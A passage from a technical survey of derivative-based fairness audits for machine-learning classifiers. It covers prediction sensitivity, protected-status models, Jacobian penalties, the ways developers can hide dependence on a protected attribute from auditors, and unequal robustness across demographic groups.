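
A second weakness is that the derivative can be small at a person's record and large nearby. Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, therefore add random noise to the record $n$ times and keep the largest value:

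$$\max_{i \le n} \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}(x + \varepsilon_i)\right|, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

This is a sampled estimate, and Ngong and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss steeper places in the neighbourhood. No data set records which predictions are truly unfair, so they trained a second network with a fairness method and labelled a prediction "unfair" if the two networks disagreed, which they call a crude approximation. The sensitivities of "fair" and "unfair" predictions had different distributions on Adult, but the distributions looked much alike on COMPAS. Adding the noise changed little on either data set.

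Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, extended the score to several classes and several features. For a classifier with $K$ class probabilities $f_1, \dots, f_K$, their accumulated prediction sensitivity is

$$P = w^\top J v = \sum_{k}\sum_{i} w_k \left|\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\right| v_i .$$

The entries of $J$ are the absolute values of the derivatives. The weights $w$ set how much each class counts, and the weights $v$ set how much each feature counts. Each set of weights is nonnegative and sums to one. Putting all the weight in $v$ on the protected attribute gives the original score, averaged over the classes.

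The small network $f(x_1,x_2) = |x_1| + 3\max(0, x_2-2)$ outputs one score, so $w = 1$. If $x_2$ is the protected feature, then $v = (0,1)$, and $P$ is 3 at the input $(1,3)$ but 0 at $(1,1.9)$. Because $P$ uses absolute values, the effects of two gendered features cannot cancel out, and a model that favours women can have the same $P$ as one that favours men.

Krishna and colleagues give every class the weight $1/K$. With 28 occupations, a change that only moves probability from "doctor" to "nurse" affects two rows of $J$, and averaging over all 28 makes $P$ a fourteenth of what the same derivatives would give with two classes. They advise using $P$ only to compare models with the same inputs and classes, though Maughan and Near would restrict its use further.

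### Deciding which features reveal gender

A text classifier takes word embeddings as input, so each word contributes $D$ numbers. One way to choose $v$ is to take a published list of gendered words, such as "she" and "father", and give the weight $1/(N_g D)$ to every coordinate of the $N_g$ listed words in the text. The formula is undefined for a text with no listed words, and it gives no weight to words that suggest a gender without naming one.

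The alternative is a protected-status model, a second model trained to predict gender from the same text. Each input's weight is proportional to the sum of the absolute derivatives of this model's gender probabilities with respect to that input. If "volleyball" appears mostly in texts about women, the protected-status model will rely on it, and the word will receive a high weight. In the examples Krishna and colleagues show, "social", "architecture" and "cheated" received more weight than most other words.

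*Prediction Sensitivity* (Maughan, Ngong and Near, 2022) applies the same idea to tables of personal data. Its score is the dot product $|\nabla A(x)| \cdot |\nabla f(x)|$, where $A$ is the protected-status model. Training $A$ requires records of protected status, but computing the score for a new applicant does not. Maughan, Ngong and Near expect false alarms, because $A$ may learn correlations that are not causal. They also argue that the score will miss no cases as long as $A$ correctly captures the correlations with protected status.

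That argument fails in at least two situations. If the protected attribute is one of the inputs, $A$ can predict it perfectly from that column alone and give the proxies no weight. A classifier that uses only proxies then gets a score of zero. And if $A$ is very confident, its output probability is nearly flat, so $\nabla A$ and the dot product are close to zero. An auditor can avoid these problems by training $A$ without the protected column and differentiating its raw score.

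Krishna and colleagues rescale $v$ to sum to one. This largely removes the effect of a flat output, but it also discards information about how strongly the features predict gender. Suppose a classifier has a single input that is unrelated to gender. That input still has a weight of 1 after rescaling, so $P$ equals the classifier's ordinary sensitivity. A report of $P$ should therefore include the accuracy of the protected-status model.

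To evaluate their score, Maughan and colleagues trained a reference classifier on data in which every person also appeared with the opposite protected attribute. They then checked whether the score was higher where the original and reference classifiers disagreed. A randomly chosen disagreement had a higher score than a randomly chosen agreement 57% to 70% of the time on Adult and 75% to 79% of the time on COMPAS, compared with 50% for guessing. The added copies differed only in the protected attribute, so the reference classifier could still discriminate through proxies, and some of the score's apparent errors may be errors in the reference classifier.

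### Why $P$ cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant

Suppose a classifier has Lipschitz constant at most $L$, with inputs and outputs measured in the same $\ell_p$ norm. Its Jacobian then stretches no vector by more than a factor of $L$. A unit step in feature $i$ has length 1 in every $\ell_p$ norm, and the Jacobian turns it into the list of derivatives of all the class probabilities with respect to that feature. No entry in a list is larger than the list's norm, so $|\partial f_k/\partial x_i| \le L$ for every class and feature. Since the weights are nonnegative and each set sums to one,

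$$P = \sum_k\sum_i w_k \left|\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\right| v_i \;\le\; L \sum_k w_k \sum_i v_i = L .$$

One input where $P$ exceeds a claimed $L$ thus disproves the claim, but a low $P$ proves nothing about $L$.

Krishna and colleagues state the theorem for a classifier trained under the Lipschitz condition of individual fairness. Their proof shrinks the distance between two inputs to zero, so the condition must hold for inputs that are arbitrarily close together. Enforcing it only between pairs of training records does not bound the derivatives at those records.

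The bound on the derivative also depends on the distance. Under a Mahalanobis fair metric with matrix $S$, a step of $t$ in feature $i$ has length $|t|\sqrt{S_{ii}}$, so the derivative can be as large as $L\sqrt{S_{ii}}$. If $S_{ii} = 100$, $P$ could be as large as $10L$ in a model that satisfies the condition.

### Agreement with human judgements

Krishna and colleagues tested whether $P$ is higher for predictions that people consider biased. They used one classifier that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography in the Bias in Bios data set, and another that predicts whether an online comment in the Jigsaw Toxicity data set is toxic. From each data set they took 900 test examples that the classifier got wrong. Three crowd workers judged whether each prediction looked biased with respect to gender, and the majority decided. The workers agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa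 of 0.43 for the biographies and 0.47 for the comments, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

The baseline was a word-swap test, which replaces "she" with "he", swaps other gendered words similarly, and adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The table gives each measure's correlation with the majority judgement.

| Measure | Bias in Bios | Jigsaw Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
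| $P$, uniform weights | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Word-swap test | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| $P$, listed gendered words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| $P$, listed words times embeddings | 0.363 | 0.295 |
| $P$, protected-status model | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| $P$, protected-status model times embeddings | 0.441 | 0.374 |

The protected-status model clearly helps, but even the best measure explains only about 19% of the variance in the judgements of biographies and 14% for comments. Uniform weights contain no information about gender and still reach 0.206 on the biographies, so part of the agreement may reflect how unstable a prediction is in general. The theorem above does not cover the two variants that multiply $v$ by the word embeddings, because their weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

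Because Krishna and colleagues sampled only errors, the correlations measure how well each score separates errors that look biased from other errors. They leave out correct predictions made for a bad reason, such as when a classifier labels a female nurse correctly because of the word "she". Krishna and colleagues chose errors to find more biased cases, and the workers judged about 55% of the biographies and half of the comments to be biased. The share would probably be much smaller for a monitor that checks every prediction. If only 5% of predictions were biased and the score separated them from the rest equally well, the correlation of 0.441 would fall to about 0.21. But correct predictions are often confident and so have small derivatives, which could make the separation easier. We can't tell from this experiment which effect is larger.

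The workers also saw only the text and the predicted label, so they could recognize a prediction that fits a stereotype but could not tell whether the classifier had used gender to make it.

The correlation depends heavily on the quality of the protected-status model. When Krishna and colleagues removed half of the female examples from that model's training data, the correlation on the biographies fell from 0.441 to 0.259, below the word-swap test. A protected-status model trained on Jigsaw and applied to the biographies reached 0.365, about the same as the word list. One trained on the biographies and applied to Jigsaw reached 0.238, worse than the word list's 0.295. Krishna and colleagues recommend using the list when no accurate protected-status model is available for the data.

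### When the attribute is yes or no

Suppose a data set records sex as $a = 0$ or $a = 1$, and a model's output is the sigmoid of $20(a - 0.5)$. At $a = 0$ the output is 0.00005 and its derivative is 0.0009, so prediction sensitivity is almost zero, but switching $a$ to 1 raises the output by 0.9999. The derivative is just as small at $a = 1$, so a monitor based on prediction sensitivity would never flag this model, even though it decides entirely by sex.

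The entire rise occurs between 0 and 1, where no person has a value of $a$. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the method of Ngong and colleagues, moves $a$ from 0 past 0.3 in only about one draw in 740, and the derivative at 0.3 is only 0.35. With more noise, some draws land near 0.5, where the derivative is 5, and the score overstates the effect of the switch fivefold.

The derivative can also be nonzero when switching the attribute has no effect. For example, the function $a(1-a)$ is zero at both $a = 0$ and $a = 1$, but its derivative at $a = 0$ is 1.

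For a yes/no attribute, changing a person's attribute and running the model again is a better test than a partial derivative. It takes one extra prediction and gives the exact effect on the model's output for that person with the other features fixed. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, also recommend comparing outputs this way for discrete features and using derivatives only for continuous ones such as age. The same advice applies to words, which are also discrete.

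### When the model uses a proxy

Now suppose that $a$ is not an input and the model's score is a feature $x = 2a + u$, where $u$ is mean-zero noise unrelated to $a$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is zero, and switching $a$ in the record does not change the score, but the average scores of the two groups differ by 2. A developer can therefore get a perfect result on the original version of prediction sensitivity by deleting the protected column.

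This example also shows that a theorem by Krishna and colleagues depends on an unusual definition of "statistical parity". They prove that $P$, with all its weight on the protected features, is zero for any model that satisfies statistical parity, by which they mean that the output does not change when the protected features change and the others stay fixed. The usual definition, which Edström and colleagues give, requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. The score $x$ meets the first definition but not the second. The score $x - 2a$ equals $u$, so it meets the second, but its derivative with respect to $a$ is $-2$. Under the usual definition, neither statistical parity nor $P = 0$ implies the other.

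Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, asks a causal question: would this person's prediction have been different if their protected attribute had been different? The attribute changes, and so does everything it causes. If being a woman led to a lower $x$, the counterfactual man has a higher one. A word-swap test changes only the listed words, and so corresponds to switching $a$ while holding $x$ fixed. The measures give different answers for the same models:

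| Score | Derivative at $a=0$ | Switching $a$ only | Causal counterfactual | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of $20(a-0.5)$ | 0.0009 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| $x$, where $a$ causes $x$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $x$, where a common cause links $a$ and $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $x - 2a$, where $a$ causes $x$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows describe the same data and model. Telling them apart requires knowing what causes $x$, which the model's derivatives don't show. A protected-status model would give $x$ the same weight in both cases, so it can show that the classifier uses a proxy, but not whether protected status caused the proxy's value.

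Krishna and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a hiring model uses education and hair length but not sex. In their synthetic data, women's hair is on average 8 units longer than men's. They recommend using the chain rule to multiply the model's derivative with respect to hair length by the rate at which hair length changes with sex. They estimate that rate as 7.98, although the paper prints the number beside the wrong feature. Their formula for the rate compares one person with everyone of the other sex, so the result depends on that person's own hair length. For a woman whose hair is the men's average length, the rate is about zero, so the model again appears not to depend on sex. Using the difference between the group averages instead would give a rate of 8 for everyone.

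Edström and colleagues apply the chain rule to a causal diagram, multiplying the derivatives along each path from the protected attribute to the prediction. If $a$ were continuous in the example above, the path from $a$ through $x$ to the score would give $2 \times 1 = 2$, which is the effect that the direct derivative does not include.

The user also has to decide which paths are acceptable. In a tool that predicts reoffending, age may affect the score directly or through the number of prior offences. The user might forbid the direct path but allow the indirect one. This is a judgement about fairness, and measuring the derivatives more accurately does not help the user make it.

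### When a developer hides the dependence

A company that knows how an auditor measures sensitivity can train its model to pass the audit. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned trained networks with a penalty on the derivative of the loss with respect to a protected feature. They then used six common methods to rank the features by importance to each prediction.

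On Adult, where sex was the protected feature, the average gradient rank of sex fell from 6.55 to 12.60 after the change, with 13 being close to last place. The average number of people for whom sex was among the five most important features fell from 1,985 to 0.1. The other five methods, including the widely used explanation tools LIME and SHAP, also ranked sex much lower. Test accuracy fell by 2.71 percentage points, and 10.29% of the test predictions changed.

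Dimanov and colleagues calculated six measures of group unfairness, including differences in approval rates and in accuracy, for ten combinations of data set and protected feature. Although sensitivity to the protected feature fell, unfairness rose in some cases, fell in others and stayed about the same in the rest. According to the appendix of the workshop version of *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, the altered networks with up to five hidden layers became consistently more unfair, while deeper networks gave mixed results. Low sensitivity therefore did not indicate whether the groups received equal treatment, though the experiment does not imply that every model with low sensitivity is unfair.

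They also construct a case with five people and a classifier that ignores age. It rejects the only young person, who deserves approval, and approves both of the older people who deserve it. The derivative with respect to age is zero, but the approval rate among deserving people is 0% for the young and 100% for the old. An example with one young person is little evidence about real lending, but it proves that a zero derivative does not limit this kind of unfairness.

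The sigmoid example suggests how a network can depend on a protected attribute while its derivatives at real records are small. Changing the factor 20 to 40 reduces the derivative at $a = 0$ from 0.0009 to 0.00000008 and makes the decision depend even more on sex. A penalty on derivatives at real records can therefore reward a steeper step between them. The altered networks were more accurate than networks trained with the protected feature held constant, which suggests that they still used it. Their average output also changed with the feature's value.

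Switching the attribute would reveal a hidden step of this kind. An auditor also needs to compare outcomes between the groups, because switching the attribute would miss dependence that had moved to proxies, such as marital status.

### Language models

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested derivative-based scores on models that detect hate speech, including BERT, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. The scores measure how much the prediction for each comment relied on words that name a race, gender or religion. The paper compared them with a word-swap score, which is the difference between the predicted probability for the original comment and the average for versions that name other groups.

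Some of the best scores used the Euclidean length of the gradient with respect to a word's embedding. Averaging the gradient's coordinates worked considerably worse, since positive and negative values can cancel. In one test, Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B on comments about race and flagged the half with the largest gradient lengths. The average word-swap difference was 5.02 percentage points for the flagged half and 0.09 for the rest. They also asked a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to pick out the biased predictions. It flagged 399, and the average difference was 4.42 percentage points for those and 2.35 for the others.

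The same scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. A word-swap test on a separate validation set ranked the four versions of each Llama and Qwen model perfectly, and no derivative-based score consistently matched it. Wang and colleagues suggest that training or prompting a model to be less biased can also alter its derivatives, so that scores from different versions are not comparable. This supports Maughan and Near's warning against comparing models, and counts against the use that Krishna and colleagues recommend.

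Of the two studies of text, Krishna and colleagues treat word swaps as a rival measure and compare them with human judgments, while Wang and colleagues treat the result of a swap as the correct answer. The results from Wang and colleagues therefore cannot show that derivatives detect bias that word swaps miss. Where a natural swap exists, running it takes only a few extra predictions and directly measures the change in the model's output. Derivatives are more useful when no list of words covers all the ways a text can reveal someone's group.

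Wang and colleagues also retrained BERT to rely less on words that name a race, and found that gradient lengths still identified its biased predictions. They contrast this with the findings of Dimanov and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues had selected the retrained models for fairness, whereas a developer trying to deceive an auditor would select for a low score.

For models that generate text, *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) measures gender bias as the total probability of male words minus that of female words among the most likely next words, averaged over many prompts. It also uses edge attribution patching, which relies on derivatives with respect to the network's internal activations, to estimate which connections produce the bias. Positive and negative differences can cancel in the average. A model that assigns a high probability to "he" after "the engineer said that" and to "she"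 after "the nurse said that" could have an average near zero, so an auditor should also report the average absolute difference.

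## Training for lower sensitivity and checking the effect on each group

Besides measuring a model's sensitivity, a developer can train the model to be less sensitive. The most direct method is a Jacobian penalty, an extra term in the training loss that makes large input derivatives costly. For training records $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|J(x_i)\|_F^2\Big],$$

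where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the derivatives at the training records but guarantees nothing about other inputs. It can also lower them without making a single decision more stable, and its effects can differ between groups of people.

### How the penalty works

*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) traces the idea to double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced in 1991 and developed in a 1992 paper. They penalized the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, hoping to improve accuracy on new data. The method is called "double" because it uses two backward passes. The first finds the derivatives with respect to the input, and the second goes back through the first to find how the size of those derivatives depends on each weight. In 2014 Gu and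 Rigazio proposed penalizing the Jacobian of the scores as a defence against adversarial examples, but they considered this too much computation and penalized each layer separately instead.

The expense comes from the number of classes $C$, because the exact Frobenius norm takes one backward pass per score. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this with a random projection:

1. Draw a random vector $v$ of length 1 with one entry per class.
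2. Compute the gradient of the weighted sum of scores $v \cdot f(x)$ with respect to the input. This takes one backward pass and gives $v^\top J$.
3. Multiply the squared length of $v^\top J$ by $C$. The average of this number over all $v$ is exactly $\|J\|_F^2$.
4. Add the result to the loss and differentiate the total with respect to the weights.

Their formula for averaging over several random vectors omits the factor $C$, but their algorithm includes it. With ten classes, using the formula as written makes the penalty ten times too weak for a given $\lambda$.

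With ten classes, the estimate from a single projection can have a standard deviation as large as 122% of the true value, according to the variance bound that Hoffman and colleagues derive. Averaging over a batch of 100 images reduces this to about 12%. In their tests, one projection per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norms as the exact calculation. When a model outputs a single score, as a credit model does, the projection is exact. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small classifier of handwritten digits and about twice as long for a larger network on CIFAR-10.

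Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori had already used the same projection in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) and found no loss of accuracy. They also found that penalizing the derivatives of raw scores worked somewhat better than penalizing those of probabilities. This fits the earlier warning that the derivatives of probabilities are close to zero wherever the model is confident.

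*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes an alternative that puts the random vector $u$ on the input side and averages $\|Ju\|_2^2$, using a forward pass. The developer can then choose which input directions to penalize, and the paper leaves out the direction of $x$ itself. A developer concerned with fairness could give $u$ the covariance $S^{-1}$, where $S$ is the matrix of a fair metric. The average is then $\|J S^{-1/2}\|_F^2$, the squared Jacobian norm under that metric. For the small network $f(x_1,x_2) = |x_1| + 3\max(0, x_2-2)$ and a metric that gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ weights of 1 and 0.01, the penalty for the gradient $(1,3)$ would be $1 + 100 \times 9 = 901$, almost all of it for depending on $x_2$.

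### What the penalty achieves

Hoffman and colleagues compared the penalty with two standard ways to reduce overfitting. Weight decay penalizes the squared weights, and dropout switches off random units during training. The table gives test accuracy in percent and the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on test images.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
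| Ordinary | 98.9 | 32.9 | 76.8 | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2 | 4.6 | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6 | 21.5 | 80.7 | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0 | 1.1 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1 | 1.2 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

On MNIST, the penalty reduces the norm by a factor of 30 without reducing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the penalty used alone lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and the combination of all three methods is 2.1 points less accurate than dropout alone. Dropout improves accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raises the norm by 60%, so a more accurate network is not necessarily less sensitive.

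The main setting to tune is $\lambda$. Hoffman and colleagues chose 0.01 on MNIST, based on accuracy and resistance to noise, and reused it on CIFAR-10 without further tuning. On ImageNet they tried values from 0.0001 to 0.001. Larger values generally made the networks more robust and less accurate, but they could typically double the distance at which an attack succeeded before accuracy fell much. On ImageNet the penalty improved resistance to attacks but did not visibly improve resistance to random noise. A value of $\lambda$ does not transfer between models whose scores or features have different scales. For example, multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies the penalty by 100.

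The penalty does not affect steep regions that contain no training records. If every record has $x_2$ below 2, the third unit of the small network is off for all of them, so the penalty does not reduce its output weight of 3. The penalty cannot move the kink either. In a ReLU network, slightly changing a bias does not change the Jacobian at a training record unless the record lies exactly on a kink, so the penalty's derivative with respect to every bias is zero.

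### Why noise during training has a similar effect

Adding small random noise to the training inputs works much like a Jacobian penalty. Suppose the loss is the squared error and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each feature, independently. To first order $f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + J\varepsilon$, and the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) + J\varepsilon - y\|_2^2 = \|f(x)-y\|_2^2 + \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2 .$$

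The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ therefore acts like a penalty with $\lambda = 0.02$. The approximation ignores the curvature of $f$, which contributes another term of order $\sigma^2$. That term is proportional to the network's error, so it is small when the network fits the data well.

Training with noise can also respond to a nearby kink, which the penalty cannot. At $(1, 1.9)$ the small network's gradient has norm 1, so the formula predicts a mean squared change in the score of 0.010 for noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. The true value is 0.017, because about 16% of the draws push $x_2$ past 2, where the score climbs steeply. Training with noise would therefore tend to shrink the third unit's weight even if every record lay just below the kink.

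Janvier and Meunier also derive the link between noise and the Frobenius norm, but they use the average change in the output, not the average squared change, so the norm gives only an upper limit. For a single score, the average change is about 0.80 times the norm, so both penalties favor lower sensitivity but are not identical.

Their main result concerns networks that learn the rate at which a physical system changes. A forecast applies such a network repeatedly, so errors build up. If the learned rate is wrong by at most $e$ and the network's Lipschitz constant is $L$, the forecast is off by at most $\frac{e}{L}(\exp(Lt) - 1)$ after time $t$. With $e = 0.01$ and $t = 10$, this bound is 220 for $L = 1$ and 2.9 for $L = 0.5$.

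Janvier and Meunier then expand the error after two steps of length $\Delta t$ from a correct starting state. If $F$ is the true rate, $F_\theta$ the learned one and $\epsilon = F - F_\theta$ the difference, the error is approximately

$$2\Delta t\,\epsilon(x) + \Delta t^2\big(J_{\epsilon}(x)F(x) + J_{F_\theta}(x)\,\epsilon(x)\big).$$

A Jacobian penalty reduces the term with $J_{F_\theta}$. Training on points interpolated between observed states reduces the term with $J_\epsilon$, because it makes the learned rates match the true ones along the path. Both methods therefore provide part of the benefit of training on whole forecasts, with far less computation.

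In the experiments, the plain norm penalty produced the worst forecasts of any method for a rotating rigid body. It helped on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, but was not the best method there. A loss that matched the system's acceleration did best on the rigid body, even beating a network trained on longer forecasts. These systems are very different from loan decisions, but the same problem can arise wherever the correct function is steep, because a penalty that pushes every derivative towards zero moves the network away from that function.

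### Limiting every layer instead

A developer can also cap the norm of each weight matrix during training, for instance by rescaling the matrix whenever an update takes its norm above a limit $c$. By the composition rule that Luo and colleagues state, a ReLU network with $k$ such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most $c^k$ for all inputs, including those far from the data. A Jacobian penalty provides no such bound, so the developer would have to compute one after training, and Jordan and Dimakis proved that even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard in the worst case.

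However, the cap also rules out many functions whose true constant is within the limit. The small network's layer norms multiply to 4.69, so scaling the same two matrices to bring that product down to 1 divides the whole function by 4.69. Its true constant then falls from 3.16 to 0.67, leaving a third of the permitted slope unused. Hoffman and colleagues note that penalizing layers separately restricts a network more than penalizing the full Jacobian does, and that several later papers reported lower accuracy on clean data and little gain in robustness.

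Networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 use more of the permitted slope, but on ImageNet they are less accurate than the best smoothed classifiers, whose layers have no such limits. Weight decay is a milder way to keep the layers' weights small. In the table above, it reduced the MNIST norm from 32.9 to 4.6 without reducing accuracy. However, it sets no limit that a developer could report, and normalization layers can undo its effect.

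### Lower derivatives without greater stability

Rescaling the scores changes the Jacobian and the margins by the same factor, so halving every score leaves the decision boundary unchanged but reduces the penalty to a quarter. Training therefore tends to shrink the scores whenever this lowers the penalty by more than it raises the ordinary loss.

Suppose the small network's score goes through a sigmoid, and an applicant at $(4,4)$ has label 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the terms for this applicant are as follows.

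| | Score | Ordinary loss | Penalty | Total | Score divided by gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 3.16 |
| All scores halved | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0125 | 0.0192 | 3.16 |

Halving the scores reduces the total loss by more than 60%, but the last column, which determines the certified radius, does not change. An auditor who compared only the gradient norms would wrongly conclude that the second network was twice as stable.

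Hoffman and colleagues take the smaller Jacobian norm on MNIST as an indication that the margins around the predictions have grown. The norm alone cannot show this, because shrinking the scores lowers the norm without moving the decision boundary. Their attack experiments are better evidence because they depend on where the boundary lies. They show a real gain, though it appears to be smaller than the fall in the norm. Attack distances typically doubled, while the MNIST norm fell almost fourfold between weight decay alone and all three methods combined. The two comparisons do not use identical baselines, but they suggest that part of the fall came from smaller scores.

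Penalizing the derivative of the loss, as Drucker and LeCun did, has the opposite weakness. For the applicant at $(4,4)$, the derivative of the loss is the derivative of the score times the prediction error, 0.00005. Doubling all scores doubles the first factor but makes the second about 20,000 times smaller, so training can reduce this penalty by making the network more confident, which again leaves the boundary where it was.

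A developer who uses either penalty should report the margin divided by its Lipschitz constant, or the distance at which attacks succeed, and compare it with the same measurement after ordinary training. When the output's numerical value matters, as with a price or a risk rating, halving it changes the prediction, and the change will show up in the measured accuracy.

### How to compare groups

Average robustness can hide a group whose decisions are much easier to change. To check for such a group, an auditor can compute a robustness measure for each person and compare its distribution across groups. The most informative measure is the person's distance to the decision boundary. A convenient way to summarize the distributions is to plot the share of each group whose distance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, for a range of thresholds.

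For most networks, computing the exact distance to the boundary is impractical. A certificate gives a lower limit on the distance and a successful attack gives an upper limit, so the share of each group farther than $\tau$ from the boundary is known only within a range. Suppose certificates show that this share is at least 60% for group A and 40% for group B, and attacks show that it is at most 75% and 70%. The true difference could range from 35 points in favour of A to 10 points in favour of B. The 20-point gap between the certified shares may exist only because the Lipschitz bound is looser around members of B.

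Jacobian norms are harder to interpret. A group with small norms may also have small margins, so the auditor should divide each person's margin by their norm and treat the result as a rough estimate, because it relies on the derivative at a single point. Comparing the largest norm in each group is particularly unreliable when the groups differ in size. If 2.3% of people in both groups fall in the steep region of the small network, a random sample of 60 people from the minority will miss that region a quarter of the time, while a sample of 2,940 from the majority will almost never miss it. When that happens, the minority appears a third as sensitive as the majority, although the groups are identical. Comparing medians, or repeatedly drawing 60 people from each group, avoids this bias.

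Estimated shares are also less certain for small groups. If about 70% of each group is farther than $\tau$ from the boundary, the 95% margin of error for the difference between groups of 60 and 2,940 people is 12 percentage points, nearly all of it due to the smaller group. A measured gap of 8 points is therefore consistent with no real gap and with one of 20 points. Testing many groups also raises the risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist, since about 5% of the comparisons will look significant even if no group differs.

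### Unequal robustness in face classifiers

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) made such a comparison for image classifiers in *Fairness Through Robustness*. They use the term "robustness bias" for cases where the members of one group are significantly closer to the decision boundary than everyone else, which makes it easier for an attacker or ordinary camera noise to change the predictions for that group. They examined 151 groups in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the face datasets Adience and UTKFace. Some groups were classes, such as an age range, and others were people of one recorded gender or race.

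They first tested the approximations on a linear model, for which they could compute exact distances. Two attacks each correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of the 151 cases (83%). Certificates from randomized smoothing did so in 101 cases (67%), compared with about 50% for guessing. Some of these errors may be unimportant, because the comparison considers only the direction of a gap and not its size. But distances are easier to approximate for a linear model than for the deep networks, whose exact distances are unknown.

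For five deep networks, the two attacks agreed on the direction 94% of the time. Both attacks look for nearby adversarial examples and may fail on the same images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Attacks and smoothing agreed at least 75% of the time on three data sets, but not far above 50% on CIFAR-100. Smoothing also measures a modified classifier instead of the original, as Nanda and colleagues point out.

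On UTKFace, where the networks predicted age, the smoothing certificates for all the networks showed below-average robustness for faces labelled Black and above-average robustness for faces labelled Asian. In one example, a change of Euclidean length 0.5 altered the predicted age group of a Black woman but not that of a white man. Predictions were also more robust for people under 15 and less robust for people between 40 and 60. If the racial groups in the data differ in age, age may explain part of the racial gap, and comparing people of the same age would separate the two effects.

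Nanda and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to the data, because some groups fared badly with every network, and partly to training, because others fared badly with only some networks. Networks pretrained on ImageNet already showed gaps after one pass through the face data. Adding the difference between groups to the training loss reduced the gaps.

For their curves, they divide the number of people who are both correctly classified and far from the boundary by the size of the whole group, so a group with lower accuracy scores worse even if its correct predictions are just as stable. Their formal definition of robustness bias, however, includes only correct predictions. An auditor who wants to separate robustness from accuracy should also include only those.

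### Robust training can widen gaps between classes

Adversarial training fits a network to inputs that an attack has altered to maximize the loss. It reduces sensitivity around the training data, but Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that some classes benefit far more than others. They trained a ResNet18 to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels per colour value on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The table gives error rates in percent.

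| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |

Under attack, the ordinary network misclassified every image, so adversarial training made all four classes more robust. But cats gained the least robustness, and their error on clean images rose the most. The gap in clean error between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points.

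Measured as a ratio, the same gap shrank slightly, from 6.3 times as many errors to 5.7, but the ratio between dogs and ships rose from 2.9 to 4.2. These mixed results leave open whether adversarial training favours easy classes or just raises all error rates. Xu and colleagues answer with a theoretical example in which two classes follow normal distributions with equal and opposite means, and the harder class is more spread out. They prove that the best robust linear classifier makes fewer errors than the ordinary one on the easy class and more on the hard class, which a general loss of accuracy cannot explain.

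A case with one feature shows how this happens. Let the easy class have mean $-2$ and standard deviation 1, and the hard class mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The ordinary classifier has its threshold at $-0.34$, with error rates of 4.8% and 12.1%. An attacker who can move each input by 1 effectively brings the means to $-1$ and 1. The best threshold then shifts to 0.24, and the error rates on unaltered data become 1.3% and 18.9%. Both classifiers have the same slope and differ only in the threshold, so comparing their Jacobians would not reveal the change in error rates.

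Xu and colleagues also tried to narrow the gaps. They gave more weight to the worst classes and trained the network against larger changes to those classes' images. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the worst class's clean error from 33.8% to 26.8% and its error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%, but the average clean error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. On photographs of house numbers, the same method improved both the average and the worst class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports gaps between classes across many data sets and architectures, which adversarial training seemed to widen. In its experiments, reweighting the classes reduced overall accuracy or robustness.

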